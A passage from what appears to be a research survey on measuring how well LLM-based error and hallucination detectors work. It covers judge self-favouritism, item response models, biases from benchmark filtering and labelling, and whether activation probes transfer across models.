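Across both benchmarks, the average change corresponded to a difference of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and about 38 points for questions with significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the researchers chose the anchors from the same results they were testing. If translation made all the anchors harder by a similar amount, the procedure would treat this as the general difficulty of the language and misjudge the other questions. People testing error detectors can avoid part of this problem by choosing anchors based on which model wrote each error, before they see any results.

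### Adding a measure of quality

LLM judges usually give scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, and their scores should depend on how good an answer is. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the quality of answers from favouritism by including human ratings in a regression:

judge's score = constant + strictness + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + dimension + error

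The regression gives each judge its own strictness, a γ for how much it favours itself and a β for how closely its scores follow the human ones. The λ term measures favouritism towards other models in the judge's family, and the dimension term allows for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and completeness. A judge that scored at random would have a β close to zero, so the regression can account for the kind of indiscriminate judging that distorted the ReaLMistake estimate.

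Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged the answers, including their own. Three trained people also rated each answer on every criterion. Among answers with equal human scores, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own higher than other models' answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

In error detection, a right-or-wrong label shows whether an answer is wrong but not how hard the error is to spot, so researchers still need results from several detectors to estimate difficulty.

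*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) uses the same regression but replaces the human scores with scores from the other judges. It compares ordinary models with diffusion models, which generate text differently, and finds that two of six judges gave lower scores to models of their own type. Using other judges removes the need for human ratings, but if most judges share a preference, the regression will count that preference as quality.

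Researchers can also add a possible cause of favouritism to the regression. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability each judge assigns to the text it is scoring and measures how much the family effect changes when the regression includes that probability. If familiar wording causes the favouritism, the family effect should shrink. The smaller figure would help explain the favouritism, but it would understate how much the judge favours models from its own family in practice.

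### Skill and strictness

Detectors can differ in strictness without affecting the estimate of g, as long as each is equally strict with every generator, because the difference then cancels out. Strictness does affect the estimate when it changes from one generator to another, as Claude's did in ReaLMistake.

Repeating the calculation on correct answers helps to show whether this has happened. For the ReaLMistake maths task, the double difference in false alarm rates is 0.43, compared with 0.83 for wrong answers. If these figures are taken at face value, about half of the apparent own-model effect is a model's general tendency to accept its own answers, right or wrong. The benchmark is too small to establish this, because GPT-4's false alarm rates on the task are based on only two or three correct answers from each generator.

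Strictness may also be related to general ability. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech, using a many-facet Rasch model with separate terms for the text, the question about it, the rater and the answer options. Across 33 models, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to need stronger evidence before they rated a comment as hateful (r = 0.52). Kamoi and colleagues saw something similar in ReaLMistake, where detectors with higher chatbot ratings tended to have higher precision but lower detection rates on GPT-4's answers. Ranking detectors by detection rate alone may therefore place some of the more capable ones too low.

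The same problem can affect ordinary tests of language models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. On a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, one model was right on all 122 questions where the answer was "yes" and wrong on all 128 where it was "no". Another did the reverse. Models that always gave the same answer would produce these results.

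Their statistical model extends the Rasch model by placing models and questions on a map:

log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance between model and question

Models do better than their overall ability predicts on questions near them on the map, and worse on questions far away. The software estimates the positions from the results, so nobody has to specify the groups in advance. A map of detectors and errors could show that a detector does unusually badly on one generator's errors, even if no public information links the two models. The map would not show whether the reason was shared ancestry or a subject the detector is weak in.

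Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers happened to be correct. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 in their total number of correct answers, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two models was right. Removing this estimated effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

Such an adjustment doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. In a separate test of 17 models, the researchers compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, by the letter of the option and by its text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but removing the effect of the letters from the first ranking lowered it to 0.88. An adjustment for own-model effects could go wrong in the same way, so researchers should check whether it improves predictions on new errors.

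### What item response models reveal about judges

The models described so far treat difficulty as the same for every detector, apart from the effect of kinship. People often judge how hard an error is to detect, but their judgments may not apply to LLMs. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings that eight people and 17 open LLMs gave to 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of each summary's quality had a correlation of 0.37.

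The researchers then measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions, which account for quality and strictness, and treated large gaps as a sign that a summary was hard to judge. On this measure, the correlation between people and LLMs was only 0.145. Of the judgments about whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, 74.7% were hard for LLMs and 50.8% for people.

The measure reflects disagreement between raters as well as difficulty, and all the LLMs were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. But the correlation was just as weak with only expert raters and the larger LLMs. Human ratings of difficulty are therefore a poor substitute for results from several unrelated detectors.

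Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used another item response model to test whether judges are consistent. They gave seven LLM judges the same texts but varied the prompt slightly by adding typing errors or line breaks or replacing some words with synonyms. The item response model has separate scoring thresholds for each prompt but holds each text's quality fixed across prompts, so it can separate the effect of the prompt from differences between the texts.

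They also calculate a reliability figure, which is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is due to real differences between texts. They take a figure below 0.7 as a sign that the model is unsuitable as a judge. Zhu objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) that the figure also depends on how much the texts differ. If the texts are all about equally good, there is little real variation to measure, and even an excellent judge will have low reliability.

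Zhu demonstrates the problem with an older reliability statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people taking it. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's marks and 0.5231 for perfect marks, although Claude marked 4.7% of the points wrongly. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

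Zhu's explanation resembles the argument about a single generator. With one judge and one prompt, the effect of the judge never varies, so no statistic can separate it from the effect of the answers. To separate them, researchers need either correct labels or more than one judge or prompt. An error detector's reliability figure from one benchmark may therefore largely reflect that benchmark's answers.

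### Few detectors and near-copies

Item response models usually rely on hundreds or thousands of examinees, but most detector studies have only five to twenty detectors. A large number of judgments doesn't make up for having so few detectors, as with the six models in *Verification Mirage*. It is also hard to divide so few detectors into ability strata, since each stratum needs both same-family and other-family detectors.

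Many AI models are also closely related, so the number of independent examinees is smaller than it looks. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models, including two versions of Mistral 7B that differ only in the last stage of training. The two versions' totals differed by 17 correct answers out of 5,761. Standard significance tests treat such models as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

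Near-copies of the generator can also hide an own-model effect. Suppose unrelated detectors catch 80% of a generator's errors and related ones catch 40%. If three of the five detectors in the "unrelated" group are undisclosed near-copies, the group's average falls to 56%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16, and an analyst would attribute the other 24 points to the difficulty of the errors.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a similar danger in panels of LLM judges. Its statistical model separates the effects of the item, the judge and the conditions, such as the order of the answers. But it estimates the item's effect from what the judges have in common, and judges with overlapping training data may agree for the same wrong reason. Correct labels prevent a shared mistake from being taken as the truth, but an error that a whole model family misses can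 still look hard for everyone, so the comparison group should include several families, with none dominating.

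## How do the making, choosing and labelling of items distort scores?

A detector can score well without finding errors if it can tell wrong answers from correct ones by other cues, such as the wording of injected errors or the style of a generator that is often wrong. Testers can also make scores differ for reasons unrelated to how well detectors find errors when they choose which answers to keep and label which ones are wrong.

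### Injected errors leave cues

Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT mostly invented on request, with benchmarks of natural errors. One of these, their own TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied passages. People labelled the answers sentence by sentence, and about 35% of the answers contradicted the passage or went beyond it.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate Mistral 7B detector for each benchmark. F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66.3% on TRIVIA+ and 67.1% on RAGTruth, both of which contain natural errors. Part of this gap comes from HaluEval's larger share of wrong answers, which raises F1, but AUROC was also lower on TRIVIA+ (0.777) than on HaluEval (0.999).

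HaluEval's passages are also much shorter, and every detector did worse on long passages. But on TRIVIA+ items with passages under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was only 72.5%. HaluEval also supplied several times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a prompt alone with no training on the benchmarks, had an AUROC of 0.815 on HaluEval, 0.825 on RAGTruth and 0.766 on TRIVIA+. So HaluEval's errors weren't much easier to detect for a model that only read the passage and the answer. They became easy for a detector trained on thousands of other HaluEval items, which suggests that it learned what ChatGPT's invented answers look like. Length is one possible cue, since Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) that wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones.

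Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how much the wording gives away. Their control compares the text of the wrong answer with the text of the reference answer:

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word, with more weight on words that few texts contain. The cosine between two texts' lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. This control doesn't check facts or use any model's internal activations, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's on the same benchmark.

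The control has an advantage because it uses the reference answer. The researchers consider this fair because the prompt in their HaluEval setup contains both the correct and the wrong answer. A detector that sees only one answer can't make the same comparison, so the 0.98 doesn't show that such a detector relies on wording. Two methods with the same AUROC may also succeed on different items.

Their test with new answers is more convincing. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. The ready-made answers also distorted the comparison between detectors. An older probe, SAPLMA, scored 0.54 on HaluEval but matched DRIFT at 0.91 on HaluBench, which the paper classes as freely written answers. HaluBench may have cues of its own, since the control reached 0.77 there.

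In these comparisons, the natural and injected errors differ in more than how they arose. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reduces these other differences by pairing bugs within the same design. For each of 42 computer chip designs written in code, it has a real bug made by a language model and an injected bug, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 injected ones (detection rates of 94.4% and 98.2%). Their false alarm rates on the correct designs were nearly the same (22% and 21%). The 504 judgments aren't independent, since they concern only 42 designs, but ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than injected ones.

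The gap can be much larger if the testers inject the errors that the detector was designed to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that checks answers a model draws from databases. The researchers planted eight kinds of error from the system's checklist. The system held back between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. Even 43.7% is unimpressive, because the system also held back about a third to two fifths of the unaltered correct answers.

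### Recognising the author instead of the error

Natural errors can also come with a cue if the benchmark combines answers from several generators. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers from generator A, which is wrong 60% of the time, and 100 from generator B, which is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60 | 40 |
| Generator B | 10 | 90 |

Imagine a detector that recognises A's style and gives all of A's answers the same high score and all of B's the same low one. A random wrong answer comes from A with probability 60/70, and a random correct answer comes from B with probability 90/130. The wrong answer therefore scores higher with probability

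6/7 × 9/13 = 54/91.

The scores are equal if the same generator wrote both answers, which has probability

(6/7 × 4/13) + (1/7 × 9/13) = 33/91.

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 54/91 + ½ × 33/91, or 0.77. The detector's AUROC is 0.5 among A's answers alone and among B's alone, so it has no ability to find errors.

Real benchmarks have similar gaps between models' error rates. In RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B's answers contained errors more than ten times as often as GPT-4's, so a detector that only told these two models apart would score an AUROC of 0.79 on their combined answers. In TRIVIA+, the error rates were 18.4% for the unnamed commercial model, 41.2% for Gemma 7B and 42.6% for Mixtral 8x7B. A detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer would score about 0.62.

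A question's source can be just as strong a clue to whether the answer is wrong. TRIVIA+ takes its questions from five older datasets, and the error rate ranges from 14.4% on questions about COVID to 50.0% on DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs. A detector that recognised only the source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.66. The best detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ scored 0.795. Nobody has shown that it used these cues, but 0.5 is clearly too low a baseline for judging its skill.

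Pooling can also hide skill. Suppose another detector separates wrong answers from correct ones perfectly within each generator, but B has an unusual style that makes all of B's answers look more suspicious than any of A's. One of B's wrong answers outranks every correct answer, but one of A's wrong answers outranks only A's correct ones. The pooled AUROC is

1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 4/13 = 37/91, or 0.41.

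By this measure, a perfect detector for either generator scores worse than guessing. Comparing only answers by the same generator gives the right score in both examples, 0.5 for the detector that recognises style and 1 for the one that finds errors.

The pooled figure can be right for users who face a mixture of generators. If a company receives unlabelled answers from both A and B, knowing that an answer probably came from A is useful evidence that it is wrong. The company could also learn from the 0.41 that no single threshold would suit both generators. Neither pooled figure is relevant to a company that uses only A.

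### Choosing the hard items

Labelling is expensive, and easy items do little to separate good models from better ones, so testers often use existing models to find hard items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this affects rankings. They used ordinary tests of language understanding, not error detection. In two of the tests, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and two others had multiple-choice questions about common sense.

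Each of 18 models served in turn as the filter, using a procedure called AFLite:

1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data and use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Discard the test questions that most of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few items.

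The researchers then gave the remaining questions to fully trained versions of all 18 models.

The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would get about a third right. But the models' ranking depended on which of them did the filtering. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is unavoidable, because a few answers can change a model's rank when the scores are close.

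A model typically dropped several places in the ranking when its own base version did the filtering, and chance can't explain the drop. No model rose, and only the weakest, which had no room to fall, kept their places. The researchers saw signs of the same penalty in ANLI, where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on two rounds of questions written to fool it.

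An invented example shows how this penalty arises. Detectors X and Y each catch 700 of 1,000 errors, and the testers keep only the 300 that X missed. When X judges these again, it catches 60 that it had missed by chance. Y has different weaknesses and catches 180. X therefore scores 20% on the benchmark and Y scores 60%, although they did equally well on the full set. Filtering with Y instead could have reversed the result. This differs from the own-model effect because it happens even if neither X nor Y wrote any of the answers. A detector related to X that misses many of the same errors would also score lower.

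Keeping only the items on which a detector was marked wrong also raises the share of labelling mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a detector judges 90% of all items correctly. It will disagree with the label on 97 of the 970 properly labelled items and 27 of the 30 mislabelled ones. If the testers keep only these 124 items, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 22%, and a perfect detector would score 78%.

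Phang and colleagues found that, in the two sentence tests, the five people who labelled each question agreed less often on the questions that survived filtering by strong models. The researchers couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with several different models might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but it would still favour disputed items.

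### How FaithBench and TRIVIA+ chose their items

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between detectors to choose summaries for people to label. The summaries came from ten models in eight families. Five detectors judged them first: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed passages with noisy text, which left 750 summaries.

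All of these detectors except GPT-3.5 Turbo also appear in the final ranking. A method that uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.3%, and most detectors scored close to 50%.

Selection by disagreement can produce such scores even if the detectors are good. Suppose five detectors each judge 80% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On a given answer, the probability that exactly three of them are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 5.1%. If testers keep only these close splits, each detector's accuracy on them is

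(20.5 × 3/5 + 5.1 × 2/5) / 25.6 = 56%.

A sixth, equally good detector whose mistakes were independent of the others' would still score 80%. True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored between 51% and 56% on FaithBench, so these results don't show how well they would do on ordinary summaries.

However, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which weren't used to select the summaries, did no better, scoring between 50% and 55%. The summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general, and the results don't show an extra penalty for the detectors used to select them. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to these challenging items. Selecting summaries on which detectors disagree also tends to leave out errors that all five detectors missed, which may be the errors users most need to be warned about.

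For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used a filter that takes less work to run, based on ROUGE, a family of measures of how much wording two texts share. They gave the questions to the commercial model and kept those where its answer scored below 0.1 against the reference answer, expecting many of these answers to be wrong. Gemma and Mixtral then answered the same questions. An appendix instead describes comparing each model's answers with the reference answers.

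If the main description is right, one generator's answers determined which questions all three answered, so the error rates may not reflect how the generators compare on ordinary questions. The filter was also inefficient, since only 18.4% of the commercial model's answers contained an error. Most of the others were sound answers that didn't resemble the reference.

A low-overlap filter also tends to exclude subtle errors, such as a sentence that matches the reference except for one wrong date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. To check it, they compared answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and answers with scores from 0.01 to 0.1, and found that the detectors' AUROC differed by about 0.05 at most. But both groups are below the cut-off, so the check doesn't measure how detectors would perform on the answers the filter removed.

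### Labels that reward length

Some benchmarks use overlap with a reference to label the answers as well. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has k words, the answer has n and the reference has m, the score is

2k / (n + m).

Janiak and colleagues examined the common rule that an answer is wrong if it scores below 0.3 for word overlap with the reference. Suppose the reference is the single word "Paris". A correct five-word answer containing it scores 2/6, or 0.33, and passes, but a correct six-word answer scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labelled wrong. A detector that flags long answers will therefore appear to find errors.

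The researchers tested six detectors on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions. They scored the detectors against the overlap labels and then against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer had the right meaning. The table shows the results for four detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, overlap labels | AUROC, GPT-4o-mini labels |
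|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Variation in internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | Consistency of internal activations across answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from last to first among these four. Perplexity lost about 31% of its original score; the paper reports a 45.9% fall because it divides the loss by the lower score. For Llama, the differences were smaller on average, and some detectors scored higher with the new labels.

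The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length can still be a real sign of error. Even with GPT-4o-mini's labels, the average length of a model's repeated answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and 0.721 for Llama, compared with 0.732 and 0.773 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers did tend to be longer in these tests, but a detector that relied on length would lose this advantage with a generator whose correct answers are also long.

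GPT-4o-mini's labels were more accurate than the overlap rule's, but it still made many mistakes. The researchers had people check 200 answers, chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed. People confirmed 73.6% of the errors that GPT-4o-mini reported and 40.1% of those that the overlap rule reported.

A stronger model can make worse labels if its instructions define the wrong task. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people check the facts in 900 answers by three small models, then asked seven LLMs to label the same answers. One prompt defined anything the reference didn't support as an error, so a correct answer failed if it added a true detail that wasn't in the reference.

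With this prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral 7B's 147 correct answers as wrong. With a prompt that told it to look for contradictions and false claims, that number fell to 40. Claude Opus 4.7's number changed much less, from 28 to 24.

These mistakes also fell unevenly on the generators. Even with the better prompt, GPT-5.4 mislabelled 40 of Mistral's correct answers, compared with 20 of Llama 3 8B's and 16 of Gemma 2 9B's. A detector that merely recognised Mistral's style would score better as a result. The overlap rule also has no single threshold that suits every generator. ROUGE-L agreed best with human judgements at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 to 0.5, and the best threshold was lowest for Mistral because its answers were longer.

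Faulty labels can make error detectors appear to have a blind spot for one generator's errors. The labels in *RTLReviewBench* come from simulations of the chip designs. Before the researchers audited these simulations, most reviewers seemed to miss 30–50% of one fine-tuned model's bugs. Without the audit, this could have been mistaken for evidence that the model's errors were unusually hard to detect.

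### Labels made by a model

When a model supplies the labels, detectors that make the same mistakes as that model gain an advantage. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, but the model labels 10 of those 40 as correct. One detector misses the same 10 errors and makes no other mistakes. Another catches all 40 and raises no false alarms.

| | True detection rate | Measured detection rate | Measured false alarm rate |
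|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that shares the labeller's mistakes | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The perfect detector flags 10 wrong answers that are labelled correct in the benchmark, so it appears to raise false alarms on 10 of 70 answers, while the weaker detector gets a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues scored detectors on TRIVIA+ against the human labels and then against labels from an LLM judge, which were right 74.9% of the time. Two of the detectors were versions of the judge, one with a few examples in its prompt and the other with a prompt rewritten by an optimisation tool. Another detector, SelfCheckGPT, used the same model as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but looked for contradictions across repeated answers.

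| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with added examples | 69.2% | 92.9% | 23.7 points |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 67.0% | 91.2% | 24.2 points |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 67.5% | 76.3% | 8.8 points |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 70.8% | 4.5 points |

The closer a detector was to the judge, the more it gained from the judge's labelling mistakes. With human labels, the four detectors scored within three points of one another, but with the judge's labels, the best and worst were 22 points apart. Random mistakes affected the detectors about equally. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, all four scores fell to about 61% or 62%.

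The two versions of the judge are an extreme case because they share both a model and most of a prompt with the source of the labels. *BrokenMath* (2025) found no such effect when it tested whether models would try to prove false theorems. The models' scores were almost identical whether GPT-5-mini or xAI's Grok 4 Fast judged their proofs. But that study ranked generators rather than detectors, and Grok's two-way verdicts were right 96% of the time. A judge that accurate makes few mistakes that another model could share, whereas about a quarter of the judge's labels for TRIVIA+ were wrong.

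Valjakka and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B label both their own and each other's answers, which allows another check for an own-model effect. With the better prompt, Gemma missed 33% of its own errors and 28% of Llama's, while Llama missed 63% of its own and 51% of Gemma's. The double difference used earlier for GPT-4 and Llama 2 gives an own-model effect of about 0.4 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of missing an error by about 1.5. But the calculation uses only 248 wrong answers, so the true effect could be close to zero. Both models also saw the reference answer, which should make them rely less on their own knowledge.

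Labels assigned by a model can also remove a related model's errors from the benchmark. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, which marked other models' answers correct if they matched its own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. If testers used these labels for a detector benchmark, they would count the shared errors as correct answers.

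A detector may learn a benchmark's labelling mistakes even if it has no tie to the labeller. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looked for items whose labels were probably wrong. One leading reward model, a model that scores answers during training, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with the model having been trained on the benchmark or over-optimised for it.

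### When injected errors are the better choice

Injecting errors into correct texts avoids some of these problems and takes little effort. Testers who make the changes themselves know what they changed and where, so they don't need a model to decide which version is wrong. They can also choose how many errors of each kind to include.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this control to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Each paper has one clean copy and three copies with about four errors each. Across the three copies, general, mathematical, numerical and citation errors each appear once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. This design gives 357 errors in 30 papers and lets researchers compare a reviewer's detection rates across error types without the paper's subject affecting the result.

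Natural errors would rarely be so evenly distributed, and the paper acknowledges that its mix may not match real mistakes. It also warns that a "subtle" error in mathematics may not be as hard to find as one in a citation. The clean copies may also contain natural errors, so a reviewer's correct detection could be counted as a false alarm.

Sometimes there is no practical alternative to injecting errors artificially. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with datasets of measurements collected from scientific papers, where nobody knows which values are wrong, so the researchers created an artificial literature and injected seven kinds of error. Their detector caught every error of unit or scale but only 78% of values copied wrongly from other papers.

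Rates for separate kinds of error can be more useful than one overall rate. If unit errors and copied errors were equally common, that detector would catch 89% of them, but if nine in ten were copied, it would catch about 80%. A small sample of natural errors could supply the real proportions. The resulting estimate would be reliable only if the injected errors of each kind were as hard to detect as the natural ones, and the results for chip designs show that they may not be.

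Another reason to inject errors is that strong generators make so few mistakes. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on mathematical descriptions of planning problems, using both injected and natural errors. For the natural errors, the researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these models would have made too few errors on the 484 problems. A set of natural errors can therefore consist mostly of weaker models' mistakes, which are easier to catch. Injected errors don't solve this, since they may not resemble the coherent mistakes that strong models make.

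There is also a method between the two. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares many detection benchmarks, uses the term "semi-natural" for errors that a model makes under conditions designed to cause them. For example, testers can withhold the passage that a model needs to answer a question. This lets them quickly collect many of the model's own mistakes, but too many will be of the kind that missing information causes.

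Injected errors are more useful for exposing a weakness than for estimating a detection rate. A detector that misses blatant injected errors will probably miss natural errors of the same kind. But a detector that catches nearly all the injected errors could still miss more than half of the natural ones, as the database checker did.

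## Do detectors that read a model's internal states carry over to other models?

Most of the detectors discussed so far work from the text of an answer. A probe instead uses activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Since every model has its own activations, a probe that works on one model may be useless on another.

### How a probe works

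A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are only two, with values of 2 and −1. If the weights are 0.8 and −0.6 and the constant is −1.2, the total is 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 1, and the probability is 73%.

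Training a probe requires labelled answers. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The trained probe scores each token as the model writes it, and a detail's score is the highest score among its tokens.

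For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the model's layers, reached 0.90. At a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate, it detected 72% of the unsupported details.

### Two meanings of "cross-model"

Papers use "cross-model" for two different tests. Suppose researchers have trained a probe on model X's activations and want to use it to check model Y's answers. In this section, the "reader" is the model whose activations the probe uses.

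| | Who wrote the answer | Whose activations the probe uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | X | X |
| New generator | Y | X |
| New reader | Y | Y |

With a new generator, X reads Y's finished answer and the probe still uses X's activations. This is possible even if Y is a commercial model whose activations are secret, but it requires running X as well. With a new reader, the probe uses Y's activations, which it was not trained on. If this worked, the probe could check Y's answers as Y wrote them, with almost no extra computation and without any labelled answers from Y.

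Researchers can also train a new probe for each model by the same method. Obeso and colleagues did this for three more models, using 2,000 labelled answers from each, and their LoRA probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fitted the SAPLMA probe separately to 12 models and got AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.94 on HaluBench. The method therefore works on many models, but these results don't show whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

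### Reading an answer that another model wrote

A language model computes its activations at each token from the text up to that point, so if it rereads its own answer after the same prompt, it produces the same activations as when it wrote the answer. When it reads another model's answer, it produces activations for text it might never have written.

A probe on the model that generated a text can use that model's uncertainty, while a probe on an outside reader depends more on what the reader has learned. Suppose a generator assigns similar probabilities to 1912 and 1913 as the date of a treaty and writes 1912. Its activations may contain traces of this uncertainty. An outside reader gets only the text, but if it has learned that the treaty dates from 1913, its activations may reflect the conflict.

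Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) on that model's own answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. AUROC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure.

This small gap may combine two opposite effects. A probe has an advantage on its own model's answers because it was trained on them, but it may be at a disadvantage there if the model reading them shares the false beliefs behind the errors. The labels could also make the probes look more transferable than they are. Claude labelled all the answers, so a probe that learned Claude's labelling habits would score higher whichever model wrote the text. In a check of 50 details, a person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels.

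Probes on larger readers did better on every generator's answers, and every probe did worse on answers from larger generators. The researchers suggest that a large generator's answers may include correct facts that a smaller reader doesn't know, which makes those facts hard to tell from errors.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested probes on models reading answers that none of them had written. The answers came from RAGTruth, which covers answering questions from passages, summarising, and writing prose from structured data. Each model receives the source material and the answer, and the probe averages the model's activations over the answer at one middle layer. The researchers trained probes for four models on 15,090 answers and tested them on 2,700 others. AUROC ranged from 0.879 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.894 for Qwen2.5 14B.

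When asked directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the same four models scored AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

All six of RAGTruth's generators appear in both the training and test data. To test a probe on unseen generators, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it with each generator left out in turn. In the strictest version, no source passage appeared in both training and testing. Leaving a generator out changed AUROC by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 across the six. They conclude that an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

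However, the retraining data usually included output from a model related to the generator left out. Three of the six generators are Llama 2 models and two are from OpenAI, so only Mistral 7B had no related model among the other five. A stricter test would leave out whole model families.

Two earlier studies probed a model that did not write the answer, although the paper is presented as the first to do so. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a linear probe on a separate "observer" model, and Obeso and colleagues ran a crossed test.

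### Training on a model's own text or on someone else's

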